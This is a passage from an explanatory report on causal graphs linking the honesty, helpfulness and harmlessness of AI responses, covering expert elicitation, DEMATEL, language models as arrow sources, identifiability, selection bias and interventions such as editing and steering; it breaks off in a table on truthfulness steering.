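Two of the three experts put T before U, two put U before S, and two put S before T. A majority vote on each pair would therefore produce a loop, even though each expert's own order is consistent. More voting won't remove the loop, so the experts need to go back to their reasons, which in this case probably refer to different levels or different moments.

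Finally, the experts give the graph a version number and a date. *Causal Evidentiary Governance* stores a digest of the final graph with every loan decision. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one arrow would change the code. This prevents a lender from quietly redrawing the graph after a complaint to make the decision look fair. An evaluator who has seen the scores might also be tempted to redraw the graph. The digest shows only that nobody has altered the graph. The graph may still have been wrong from the start, and the study recommends regular reviews. When a review changes an arrow, the evaluator should publish a new version and keep the old one with the results that relied on it.

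### Why a missing arrow is the stronger assumption

Including a doubtful arrow is more cautious than leaving it out. An arrow from T to S allows for a direct effect of any size, including zero, but if the experts omit it, they assume the effect is exactly zero.

Suppose the experts settle their dispute by leaving out T → S. If the graph omits no common causes, it then predicts that honesty and harmlessness are unrelated among responses with the same kind of question and the same value of U. For example, among answers that respond to a risky question and lead to a sound decision, if 90% of the true ones are harmless, 90% of the false ones should be too. Scores could contradict this prediction. With the arrow, the graph makes no such prediction, because the two rates could differ.

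The loan study shows how serious an omission can be. It uses the graph to calculate a "causal harm rate", which is the share of applicants whose decision changes when their gender is changed and the change can spread only along inadmissible arrows. The test used 10,000 simulated applicants, with gender and age patterns based on Palestinian banking statistics. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew which effects were present.

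In a simulation with direct discrimination, the correct graph gave a harm rate of 0.430, far above the study's limit of 0.05. Leaving out the arrow from gender to the decision reduced the rate to 0.012, the same as in a simulation with no discrimination. Adding an incorrect arrow to the correct graph raised the rate only slightly, to 0.445.

The rate counts only effects that travel along arrows in the graph, so the fall to 0.012 follows almost directly. The danger is still realistic, because anyone who uses a graph to trace harm will miss harm that travels by a route they left out. The simulation provides little evidence of how often experts draw the right arrows, because the researchers chose the true effects themselves.

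Omitting a variable is a similar but larger assumption. If the experts forget Q, they leave out all three of its arrows, and the association Q creates between T and S will look like an effect of one on the other.

Experts should not draw every arrow they can think of, though. A graph with every possible arrow makes no predictions that scores could contradict, and estimating effects from it usually takes more data. An arrow in the wrong direction can do as much damage as a missing one. Suppose honesty (T) affects helpfulness (U), but the experts draw U → T. The evaluator would then treat U as a common cause of T and S and hold it fixed, which would remove the part of honesty's effect that runs through the reader's decision. That part may be most of the effect. When experts know which way an effect would run but are unsure whether it exists, they should generally include the arrow.

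### Ratings from a crowd

A few experts may not know enough to fill in a large graph. Lin and colleagues argue for collecting causal judgements from many people, each of whom may know only part of the system. They cite an earlier study that combined the judgements of about 100 participants into a network of 394 variables.

They also ran a small survey. Twenty participants judged pairs of variables from Asia, a standard test graph with eight variables about lung disease, without seeing the graph. The survey design has two kinds of question. One asks about direct influence, with answers of 1 for an arrow from A to B, −1 for an arrow from B to A, and 0 for neither. The other asks how strongly the participant believes that A is "upstream" of B, on a scale from −10 to 10. The upstream question includes indirect effects, so smoking could get a high rating as a cause of breathlessness even from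 someone who thinks it works entirely through lung disease.

A high upstream rating therefore helps order the variables but does not justify drawing an arrow between them. If a crowd rated T → S at +8, both experts in the earlier dispute could accept that rating and still disagree about whether to draw a direct arrow from T to S.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If four people rate a pair at 8, 8, −8 and −8, the average is 0, the same as if all four saw no connection. The ratings in the survey varied widely between participants and between pairs, so anyone using this method should look at the spread as well as the average.

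Lin and colleagues suggest considering how much of the system each person knows, how accurate and how confident they are, and whether they are answering in good faith. For example, a lung specialist may be right about every disease in the graph but know nothing about the effects of travel, while a general practitioner may have an opinion on everything and make more mistakes. In a simulation with one good expert, three moderate ones and one poor one, giving more weight to the more accurate experts recovered the true causal order more clearly than a simple average. In practice, it is hard to find out who is accurate, and for T, U and S there is no accepted graph to test people against.

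### DEMATEL and arithmetic on opinions

Some methods turn experts' ratings directly into numbers that look like causal effects. The best known is probably DEMATEL (decision making trial and evaluation laboratory), which the Battelle Memorial Institute's Geneva research centre developed. *DEMATEL Technique* (Si, You and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 346 papers that applied it. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) still describes it as a way to analyse causal relationships among criteria, so someone who wants a causal graph of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness could easily come across it.

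Each expert rates the direct influence of every factor on every other from 0 (none) to 4 (very high), and the analyst averages the ratings. Suppose the averages are 3 for T → U, 2 for T → S, 1 for U → S and 0 for everything else. The analyst adds up each row of the table:

| | to T | to U | to S | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from T | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| from U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| from S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

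Dividing every rating by the largest row sum, 5, gives a new table, N, with 0.6 for T → U, 0.4 for T → S and 0.2 for U → S. The next step adds the indirect influences. Multiplying N by itself gives the influences that pass through one intermediate factor, multiplying by N again gives those that pass through two, and so on. *A DEMATEL-Based Completion Method for Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrix in AHP* (2016) gives the sum as

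N + N² + N³ + … = N(I − N)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here there is only one indirect route, from T through U to S, so the total influence of T on S is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The other two totals stay at 0.6 and 0.2. The analyst then subtracts the influence that each factor receives from the influence that it gives:

| | Gives | Receives | Net influence |
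|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.12 | 0 | +1.12 |
| U | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| S | 0 | 0.72 | −0.72 |

Sabzian and colleagues call a factor with a positive result a "net cause" and one with a negative result a "net effect". Honesty would be a net cause, and helpfulness and harmlessness would be net effects.

The 0.52 is calculated from opinions about whether an influence is "low" or "high". Nobody has changed the honesty of a response to see what happens, so 0.52 shouldn't be read as the amount by which harmlessness would rise if someone raised honesty by one point. Adding up the routes in this way would give that total effect if the inputs were measured effects in a causal model where all effects are linear.

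The size of the result also depends on which other criteria are on the list. Suppose the experts add a fourth criterion, citation quality, and rate the influence of honesty on it at 4. Citation quality influences none of the other criteria. The largest row sum is now 9, so the total influence of T on S becomes 2/9 + 3/9 × 1/9, or about 0.26. This is half the earlier value, even though the experts' ratings of the influences among honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness haven't changed.

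The scale has no negative numbers either. If more helpful answers made harm more likely, as with the would-be bomber, the route through U should reduce the effect of honesty on harmlessness. With the same strengths, the total would be 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. An expert who rates only the strength of an influence cannot express this, so the method adds the 0.12 instead of subtracting it.

DEMATEL can produce an arrow that the experts rejected. Analysts often draw only the influences above a threshold, and Si and colleagues list the average of all the total influences as one option for that threshold. If the experts had rated T → S at 0, the largest row sum would be 3 and the total influence of T on S would be 1 × 1/3, or 0.33. That is above the average of 0.19, so with that threshold the map would show an arrow from honesty to harmlessness.

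The ratings may still be useful, because they show which links the experts consider strong and, where experts differ widely, which pairs to discuss. A developer who wants to predict the effect of an edit would do better to ask the experts for that prediction directly. For example, the developer could ask how many of 100 harmful answers would become harmless if an editor corrected their false claims, and then test the experts' estimates in an experiment.

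### Language models as a source of arrows

A language model can answer hundreds of questions about pairs of variables in minutes, so researchers may be tempted to use one instead of experts. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, using 12 models with publicly available weights and six published causal graphs from fields such as medicine and ecology. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked the models whether the first directly causes the second, using five styles of prompt.

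The models tended to propose far too many arrows. On a graph about the state of rivers, the larger models found about 60% of the published arrows on average, but only about 22% of the arrows they proposed were in the published graph. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, about 2% of the proposed arrows were in the published graph.

False arrows were especially common between variables that were causally connected in some other way. The models proposed a direct arrow for 40.0% of the pairs with only an indirect effect and for 36.0% of the pairs whose arrow ran the other way, compared with 28.2% of other pairs without an arrow. They were also overconfident, stating a confidence of at least 80% for more than 80% of the false arrows in the indirect and reversed groups. These weaknesses matter for a graph of T, U and S, because people can easily agree that the criteria are connected but find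 it harder to decide which effects are direct and which way they run.

Asking the models the same question in several ways helped somewhat. Kumar and colleagues took the larger models' arrows and kept only those with at least 80% agreement across prompts. This cut the number of arrows by 44.7% and raised the share that matched the published graph from 25% to 33%. On average, agreement between prompts or between models also predicted accuracy better than the models' stated confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant across the six graphs.

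The published graphs reflect their makers' choices about detail, so some of the "false" arrows may be reasonable. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models of 2026 might do better. But results may be worse for evaluation criteria, because five of the models seemed to have had some prior exposure to one of the test graphs, and there seems to be no validated graph of T, U and S that a model could have been trained on.

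Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that language models should never decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. One of their reasons is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph relates each variable only to its direct causes. In "it rained, so the ground is wet, so people walk carefully", the model uses the rain to predict how people walk, even though the rain doesn't matter once we know whether the ground is wet.

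This argument seems too strong. The way a model predicts words does not settle whether it can report causal knowledge that people have written down. A medical student can learn from a textbook that smoking causes cancer without running an experiment. Wu and colleagues' other main objection is more convincing. They point out that some researchers put known causal links into the prompt, so the model only has to repeat them. This inflates the results when the test is meant to measure whether a model can discover causal links. It matters less to a developer who wants a summary of known pharmacology, but good results on well-studied topics may not carry over to new ones.

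Wu and colleagues do allow language models to help an algorithm search for a graph, as long as data determine the result. For example, a model can suggest which arrow to remove from a loop. It can also remove unlikely pairs of variables before the search begins, which partly conflicts with their rule. Unless a later step can restore those pairs, the model's output alone rules out arrows between them, and ruling out an arrow is a stronger assumption than allowing one.

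Aziz and Brookhart's study of statins suggests that models can leave out important variables too. They collected 15 graphs from GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that newer ones have replaced, and compared them with seven risk factors from a standard score for heart disease. Seven of the graphs included six of the factors, but none of the 15 included race. Some graphs came with references, and in one case four of the ten references did not exist. Repeating a prompt could produce a different set of variables. Aziz and Brookhart conclude that the models may be useful for brainstorming but cannot replace an expert's judgement.

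For the chatbot, a developer could ask a language model for possible common causes of T and S, or for a situation in which a proposed arrow would fail. Pharmacists can check these suggestions quickly, and a bad one does little harm. It is better to ask for them after the experts have answered separately, so that the model's list does not influence all the experts in the same way. If the same model also scores the responses, the way it connects the criteria could shape both the graph and the scores, and a match between the two would then be weak evidence that the graph is right.

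## What scores alone can and cannot identify

A developer who has a graph of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness (T, U and S) might hope to check its arrows against a large file of scores. Scores can rule out some graphs, but they often leave several that disagree about what an edit would do. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a precise definition of the problem. A quantity, such as the effect of U on S, is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also agree on that quantity:

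P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ E(M₁) = E(M₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the models, P is the probability distribution of the scores each model produces, and E is the effect. A single counterexample shows that an effect is not identifiable. The earlier table of 1,000 responses provides one, because it is consistent with an arrow in either direction between honesty and harmlessness.

Scoring more responses would not help, because both models would still predict the same scores. Pearl notes that a statistician's initial guess about a number tends to matter less as the sample grows, but a causal assumption matters just as much. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) describes a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. For a model that correctly predicts observed data, there is generally another that makes the same predictions about those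 data but different predictions about interventions.

The examples here assume that each score equals the criterion it measures. Recovering a hidden quality from the scores of several judges is a separate problem.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Scores contain some information about arrows because a graph implies that certain criteria should be unrelated. Suppose that arrows connect U to both T and S, and that there is no arrow between T and S:

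| Arrangement | T and S in all responses | T and S in responses with the same U |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: T → U → S, or S → U → T | Related | Unrelated |
| Fork: T ← U → S | Related | Unrelated |
| Collider: T → U ← S | Unrelated | Related |

In the chain from honesty (T) to harmlessness (S), honesty affects harmlessness only through helpfulness (U), so honesty makes no difference to harmlessness among equally helpful responses. In the fork, honesty and harmlessness are related only because helpfulness affects both, so holding helpfulness fixed removes the relationship. In the collider, by contrast, holding a common effect fixed can make unrelated criteria look related.

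Given some assumptions, an evaluator who finds the collider's pattern can therefore infer the direction of both arrows, but the other pattern fits both a chain and a fork. Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states a theorem by Verma and Pearl that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

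If arrows connect all three pairs of criteria, the graph has no v-structure, because any two parents of the same variable are connected. T, U and S have six possible causal orders, and the six resulting graphs are all Markov equivalent.

*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) calls an arrow in a graph without loops reversible if turning it round produces an equivalent graph. U → S is reversible whenever T has arrows to both U and S. It is no longer reversible if the experts leave out T → S, as one of the pharmacists' colleagues proposed. Reversing U → S would then turn the chain T → U → S into the collider T → U ← S, and the scores could distinguish the two, so an assumption about one arrow can make the direction of another testable.

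### Different graphs with the same correlations

A worked example shows how far equivalent graphs can disagree. Let U be how useful a response is to the person who asked for it, whatever they want it for, and suppose that many of the requests have harmful uses. All three criteria are standardised, which means that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all effects are linear. The invented effects, in standard deviations, are:

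- T → U: 0.5, because accurate answers are more useful
- T → S: 0.4, because accurate answers avoid accidental harm
- U → S: −0.3, because useful answers also help people who intend harm

Nothing else affects more than one of the criteria. Pearl credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with rules for calculating correlations from a diagram like this. Multiply the effects along each route between two criteria, ignore routes that pass through a common effect, and add up the results:

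- T and U: 0.50
- T and S: 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.25
- U and S: −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.10

An evaluator who regresses S on U alone, fitting a straight line to the two scores, gets a slope of −0.10. This understates the effect of usefulness, because accurate responses tend to be both more useful and safer. Adjusting for T means comparing responses that are equally honest, which gives

(−0.10 − 0.50 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.50²) = −0.30

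This is the correct effect, but only if the arrow runs from U to S. Suppose instead that it runs from S to U, perhaps because a chatbot first decides which dangerous details to leave out, and leaving them out makes the answer less useful. Let the effects be 0.25 for T → S, 0.56 for T → U and −0.24 for S → U. The correlations are then:

- T and S: 0.25
- T and U: 0.56 + 0.25 × (−0.24) = 0.50
- U and S: −0.24 + 0.25 × 0.56 = −0.10

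These match the earlier correlations exactly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlations describe everything about how they vary together, so no analysis of the same scores could distinguish the two graphs. Yet making responses one standard deviation more useful lowers S by 0.30 if U affects S, and has no effect on S if S affects U.

Other graphs fit too. Suppose there is no arrow between U and S, and nobody has recorded how many warnings each response contains. Warnings make a response less useful (−0.45) but safer (0.5), and are unrelated to its accuracy. With effects of 0.5 for T → U and 0.25 for T → S, the correlation between U and S is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.45 × 0.5, which is again −0.10.

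| Graph | Total effect of U on S | Total effect of T on S |
|---|---|---|
| T → U, T → S, U → S | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| T → U, T → S, S → U | 0 | 0.25 |
| U → T, U → S, T → S | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| S → T, S → U, T → U | 0 | 0 |
| T → U, T → S, unrecorded warnings affect U and S | 0 | 0.25 |

The table also shows that an effect can be identifiable even when the graph is not. If experts agree that honesty comes first in the causal order and has no common cause with the other two criteria, its effect on harmlessness is 0.25 whichever way the arrow between U and S runs. A developer who only wants to know what correcting false claims would do doesn't need to settle the direction of that arrow.

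The scores rule out the popular explanation that a single common factor, such as the general quality of a response or a judge's halo, produces all the correlations. If the factor correlates with T, U and S at a, b and c, and nothing else connects them, the three correlations are ab, ac and bc. Their product is (abc)², which cannot be negative. Here the product is 0.50 × 0.25 × (−0.10) = −0.0125, so a common factor cannot be the only cause, though it could still contribute.

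A positive product would not prove that there was only one factor. If U and S had correlated at +0.10, a² would have to be 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.10 = 1.25, which is impossible because a is a correlation and cannot be greater than 1. Even when a single factor fits, a graph with arrows between the criteria may fit too.

### When independence is a poor guide to the arrows

Inferring arrows from patterns of independence usually requires three assumptions. The first, the causal Markov condition, is that a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects once its parents are held fixed. The second is that there are no hidden confounders, so every common cause of two variables is either in the graph or constant throughout the data. The third, faithfulness, is that the data contain only the independencies that the graph implies.

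Criteria whose definitions overlap can break the Markov condition. Suppose accuracy, candour and caution are unrelated and have equal variance, and a rubric scores honesty as accuracy plus candour, and harmlessness as accuracy plus caution. The two scores correlate at 0.5 although neither affects the other. *Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses sums like these to show why the variables in a graph must be properly distinct.

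The condition can also fail if a variable is too coarse. Suppose an evaluator records 200 questions only as "risky", although half are about one interacting medicine and half are about several. Answers to the simpler questions are honest 90% of the time and harmless 90% of the time. For the harder ones, both figures are 30%. Within each half, honesty and harmlessness are unrelated. But across all 200 questions, 90 of the 120 honest answers are harmless (75%), compared with 30 of the 80 dishonest ones (37.5%). Holding the kind of question fixed at "risky" doesn't remove the association, because that label covers questions of very different difficulty.

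Holding a recorded cause fixed may also fail to remove a correlation if that cause is one step removed from the real one. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, gives the example of a television with an unreliable switch that turns on the sound and picture together or not at all. Even when the switch is on, the sound and picture are still correlated, because both depend on whether the circuit is closed. Holding that fixed removes the correlation. Similarly, a chatbot might follow a developer's instruction to be careful only some of the time. Its honesty and harmlessness could remain correlated among responses with that instruction, because both depend on whether it was actually careful.

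Hidden confounders are especially likely when an evaluator pools scores from different sources. Spirtes and colleagues quote an example from the statistician Udny Yule, who imagined an attribute that is not inherited but that half of all fathers and sons have, and only 10% of mothers and daughters. If someone combines records from equal numbers of father-son and mother-daughter pairs, about 43% of the children whose parent has the attribute also have it, compared with 30% of all children. Combining the responses of a strong chatbot and a weak one could similarly make honesty and harmlessness look related. The confounder here is which chatbot wrote each response, so the evaluator should record it or analyse each chatbot separately.

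Hidden causes also make it harder to infer the direction of arrows from the one pattern that seemed to settle it. If T and S are unrelated overall but related among responses with the same U, the graph could be T → U ← S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same pattern can also arise with no arrows between the three variables, if one hidden variable affects T and U and another affects U and S.

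### Effects that cancel out

Faithfulness fails when one criterion affects another in two ways that cancel out. In the linear example, honesty (T) raises harmlessness (S) directly by 0.4 and lowers it through usefulness (U) by 0.15. If the direct effect were also 0.15, T and S would be uncorrelated, but U would still correlate with both. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would then infer the collider T → U ← S and conclude that making responses more useful has no effect on harmlessness, when it would still lower S by 0.30.

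Defenders of the faithfulness assumption reply that exact cancellation is very unlikely. Spirtes and colleagues prove that in linear models the combinations of effects that produce it have measure zero, just as an infinitely thin line on a dartboard has no area. This is a good reason not to expect cancellation when the sizes of the effects are unrelated, but sometimes they are linked. According to *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, complex evolved systems that have mechanisms for maintaining equilibrium are highly likely to violate faithfulness.

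A chatbot could contain a similar mechanism if its safety filter added more warnings to more usable instructions. The usability would increase the risk, the warnings would reduce it, and a well-adjusted filter would keep the overall risk about constant. The scores would then show no relation between usefulness and harmlessness. A developer might conclude that usefulness carries no risk and remove the warnings, which would increase the overall risk.

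Near-cancellation is also a problem. *When Dependence Disappears* points out that a very weak relation may look like none in a limited sample. If the direct effect of T on S were 0.20, their correlation would be 0.05. With 400 responses, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about that much. The evaluator would need around 3,100 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level. Some methods therefore assume strong faithfulness, which also excludes relations close to zero. However, *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* warns that this assumption may be false with high probability in many domains.

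### Information beyond independence

Methods that use the shape of the data's distribution as well as its independencies can identify more of the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Shimizu and others for continuous variables with linear effects. The data determine the whole graph if the sources of unexplained variation are independent of each other and the unexplained variation is normally distributed in at most one variable. Similar results hold for most nonlinear effects when the unexplained variation is added to the effect. Under these assumptions, data on just two variables can show which one affects the other.

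These are exceptions to the claim that causal direction cannot be inferred from observed data, although they replace expert assumptions about arrows with assumptions about the form of the effects. They are hard to apply to typical evaluation scores. A score from 1 to 5 or a yes-or-no verdict is discrete, and discrete data can identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence unless we make assumptions about how causes combine. The shape of the score distribution may also come from the judge. If a judge rarely gives a 1 or a 5, the scores will bunch in the middle whatever the responses are like.

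### How selection changes a correlation

All these calculations assume that the evaluator sees every response. Even a mild filter of the kind in the earlier example of 400 responses can badly distort a correlation.

Let two criteria be independent, standardised and normally distributed, and keep only the responses whose total is above average. The filter reduces the variation in the total but leaves the variation in the difference between the criteria unchanged. Before filtering, the total and the difference vary equally. Afterwards, the total has only 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, of its former variance. The correlation among the remaining responses is

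(0.363 − 1) / (0.363 + 1) = −0.47

Keeping only the top 10% of responses makes the correlation −0.71. Selection can also hide a real relation. If the criteria correlated at +0.47 across all responses, keeping only the better half would reduce the correlation to zero.

Evaluators may not notice that the results they see have been filtered. A company might publish only its best models, or a chatbot might write several answers and show the user the one with the highest total score. A trade-off between two criteria among those models or answers is weak evidence that improving one criterion damages the other. Keeping the discarded responses, or a random sample of them, lets evaluators check whether the trade-off remains when those responses are included.

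### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for T gave the correct effect of U on S in the linear example, but adjusting for more variables does not always help. Pearl gives a rule, the back-door criterion, for choosing them. To estimate the effect of X on Y, an evaluator can adjust for a set of variables that meets two conditions:

1. The set contains no direct or indirect effect of X.
2. The set blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

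A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables blocks a path if it includes a variable that is not a collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor any of its effects.

If Z stands for the chosen variables, the effect comes from

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z)

where the sum covers every combination of their values. The calculation for routine and risky questions used this formula, with the kind of question (Q) as Z. The formula also needs enough data, since an evaluator cannot compare honest and dishonest answers to risky questions if the file contains only honest ones.

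In the linear example, an evaluator estimating the effect of U on S should adjust for T, because the path U ← T → S has an arrow into U. If Q affects all three criteria, the evaluator should also adjust for Q to block U ← Q → S. Without Q, no arrow points into T, so estimating the effect of T on S requires no adjustment, and the plain regression gives the total effect of 0.25. Adjusting for U would break the first condition and give 0.40, which leaves out the harm that honesty does by making responses more useful.

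Adjusting for user ratings is also a mistake, for the same reason as selecting on a total score. Suppose that usefulness (U) and safety (S) are unrelated, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in either raises the rating by 0.5 standard deviations. Among equally rated responses, U and S will correlate at −0.33, because a less useful response must generally be safer to receive the same rating.

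Adjusting for something recorded before the response can cause the same problem. For example, a company might flag a question for review if it comes from a paying customer or concerns a dangerous topic. In this example, paying customers get more useful answers and dangerous topics lead to less safe ones, but the flag affects neither usefulness nor safety. Every flagged question from a non-paying customer concerns a dangerous topic, so among flagged questions, less useful answers will tend to be less safe. Adjusting for the flag creates this association. Pearl therefore advises great caution about the common practice of adjusting for as many earlier measurements as possible.

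### What expert assumptions add

Experts can make an effect identifiable without supplying any numbers. In the linear example, they only have to accept that T affects U and S, that S does not affect U, and that the criteria have no hidden common causes. They can then calculate the −0.30 from the scores. If no common causes are missing, experts who want only the effect of U don't need the whole graph, because adjusting for the parents of U is enough.

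Knowing the order of the variables is particularly useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Pearl under which the data then determine the whole graph, provided that the Markov condition holds, there are no hidden common causes, and each arrow makes some difference to the probabilities. The theorem does not require full faithfulness. For each variable, the analyst starts with all the earlier variables and removes those that make no difference once the others are known. The variables that remain are its parents. If experts agree that the claim comes before the reader's decision and the decision before any harm, scores could in principle settle their dispute about a direct arrow from T to S.

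The theorem also requires that every combination of values be possible. The 2021 definition of helpfulness violates this condition because it excludes harmful help. Separating the definitions therefore affects both what the scores can identify and what the arrows mean.

Experts can also have reason to reject the graph that best matches the data. Spirtes and colleagues discuss figures that the statistician Edward Simpson invented for 52 patients. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. Yet survival is higher with treatment than without it among both men (62% versus 57%) and women (44% versus 40%). The only graph faithful to these figures has arrows from treatment and survival into gender. Anyone who knows what the variables mean will reject that graph and accept that two influences have cancelled out.

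A single wrong expert assumption can reverse a conclusion. Given the earlier correlations of 0.50, 0.25 and −0.10, the experts might now say that honesty (T) affects harmlessness (S) only through usefulness (U). They might also suspect that an unrecorded variable, such as the topic's obscurity, affects T and S but not U. Adjusting for T cannot give the effect of T itself, and we cannot adjust for the topic because it was not recorded.

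Pearl shows that the effect can still be identified by multiplying two other effects. The effect of T on U is 0.5, and the effect of U on S, adjusted for T, is −0.30. The effect of honesty on harmlessness is therefore −0.15, and the unrecorded variable accounts for the remaining 0.40 of their correlation. If there is instead a direct arrow from T to S and no hidden common cause, the effect is +0.25. Both graphs fit the scores exactly, so the developer should report both figures and their assumptions until an experiment on edited responses can decide between them.

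## Settling the direction of an arrow by intervention

Time order often shows which way an arrow runs. A wet pavement, for example, cannot have caused rain that fell an hour earlier. The pharmacists could use time order because they defined helpfulness (U) as the reader's decision and treated harm as something that happens afterwards. A judge who scores only the response sees neither the decision nor the harm. The judge marks one finished text for honesty (T), U and harmlessness (S), so none of the three comes before the others.

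To find the direction of an arrow between two properties of a text, an evaluator has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject or change one property and see what happens to the other. The order of the sentences doesn't show the direction, because a warning in the last line can make the advice in the first line safer. The order in which the judge fills in the score sheet doesn't show it either.

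### What an edit can show

In the earlier linear example, the same scores fitted both an arrow from U to S and an arrow from S to U. An editor could tell them apart by changing each criterion in turn:

| Edit U: does S change? | Edit S: does U change? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | U → S |
| No | Yes | S → U |
| No | No | A common cause, or a filter on which responses the evaluator sees |
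| Yes | Yes | The definitions overlap, or the edits changed more than one thing |

The same test works for T and S. Suppose an evaluator has 100 answers that each contain a false claim about a drug interaction. An editor prepares two versions of each answer. One corrects the claim, and the other rewords an unrelated sentence, so that both differ from the original by about the same amount. Pharmacists who don't know which version they are reading judge whether it would harm a typical reader. If they consider 75 of the corrected answers harmless but only 30 of the reworded ones, the correction raised the share judged harmless by 45 percentage points.

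For the reverse test, the editor leaves the claims unchanged and adds "show this to a pharmacist before you take anything". The pharmacists might now consider 60 of the answers harmless, but all 100 still contain a false claim. The arrow runs from T to S because changing T changed S, but changing S did not change T.

### Arguments about each arrow

The main argument for an arrow from honesty to helpfulness is that people make better decisions with accurate information. But honesty includes admitting ignorance, and "I don't know" may be an honest answer that is of little use. An editor should therefore test accuracy and expressed confidence separately, by correcting the claim in one version and expressing suitable doubt in another. Readers can then say what they would do with the tablets.

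**Honesty to harmlessness.** A false claim can lead someone to take a dangerous dose, but many falsehoods do no damage, such as a wrong date for the discovery of ibuprofen. Some truths do harm, such as the critical but distressing medical information that Huang and colleagues mention. These cases suggest that the size and sign of the effect may vary from one question to another, not that the arrow is missing. An evaluator could correct false claims in several groups of questions and report a separate effect for each group.

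**Helpfulness to harmlessness.** Technical details about a weakness in a computer system help the person who has to repair it, but they also help an attacker. More useful advice about a sore back, by contrast, probably makes the reader safer. To test the arrow, an editor could remove one necessary step from accurate answers about computer security, which makes them less useful without making them false. Security specialists could then judge how much an attacker could still do. The result would depend on who is likely to ask. Huang and colleagues note that a malicious user can delete a moral disclaimer and use the rest of the answer.

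**Harmlessness to helpfulness.** Warnings and omitted details can make an answer less helpful, but harmlessness (S) may not be what lowers helpfulness (U), since a warning makes an answer longer whether or not it prevents any harm. In an answer about tablets, an editor could compare a warning that prevents harm with an equally long one that prevents none, such as advice to store the tablets out of direct sunlight. If both lower U by the same amount, the extra text causes the loss, and the graph doesn't need an arrow from S to U.

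**Capability to all three.** A more capable model knows more pharmacology, gives more useful advice and spots risks better. It can also give a would-be poisoner better instructions, so the total effect of capability on harmlessness could be positive or negative. Comparing a large model with a small one is a poor test because the two usually also differ in their training. A narrower intervention would give the same model a drug reference for a random half of the questions. This changes what the model can find out without changing its training, but it tests only one part of capability.

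### Interventions that change several things

Editing answers by hand is slow, and developers usually want to improve the model rather than individual answers. They can change the prompt, retrain the model or steer it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes.

| Intervention | What it sets directly | Where the result applies | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
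| Edit a response | Chosen words | That response | Length, fluency and anything the editor adds |
| Change the prompt | The instructions | The model's answers under that prompt | Tone, format and how often the model refuses |
| Steer the model | Part of its internal activity | The model while the steering is on | Any behaviour that uses the same part |
| Retrain the model | The training data or the reward | The new model | Whatever else the new data teach |

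Suppose a new prompt raises the share of honest answers by 10 percentage points and the share of harmless ones by 8. The prompt may have made the answers safer by making them more honest. But it may also have led the model to recommend a pharmacist more often, just as the editor of the ibuprofen answer added that advice to the correction. The rise in S therefore does not prove that T affects S.

A second intervention can narrow this down. Suppose the drug reference also raises honesty (T) by 10 points but harmlessness (S) by only 1. If both interventions affected S only through T, and in the same way, they should have raised S by about the same amount. Since they didn't, either at least one of them affected S by another route, or they improved different kinds of honesty. Equal gains would have supported the arrow from T to S, though both interventions could still share a side effect that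 raises S.

Commey's small experiment shows how unpredictable a prompt's effects can be. The generic rules that reduced the model Qwen 2.5's passes on citation tests raised its passes on data extraction from 4 to 22 out of 30. With the same rules, another model, Llama 3, went from 19 to 22 passes on the citation tests, although a difference of three could easily be chance. Commey also tried guidance to respect each task's format and sources, in case conflicting instructions had caused the drop in Qwen's citation passes. Citation passes still fell, from 26 to 21 for Qwen and from 19 to 16 for Llama.

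These tests don't score T, U and S, so they can't support an arrow at any level. But they suggest that a prompt's effect in one task or model may not carry over to another.

### Steering a model towards the truth

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model more truthful weakens its refusals. They trained a small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity that led to false answers, and they steered the model the opposite way. They then measured the steered model's accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and how often it complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject test sets.

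| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
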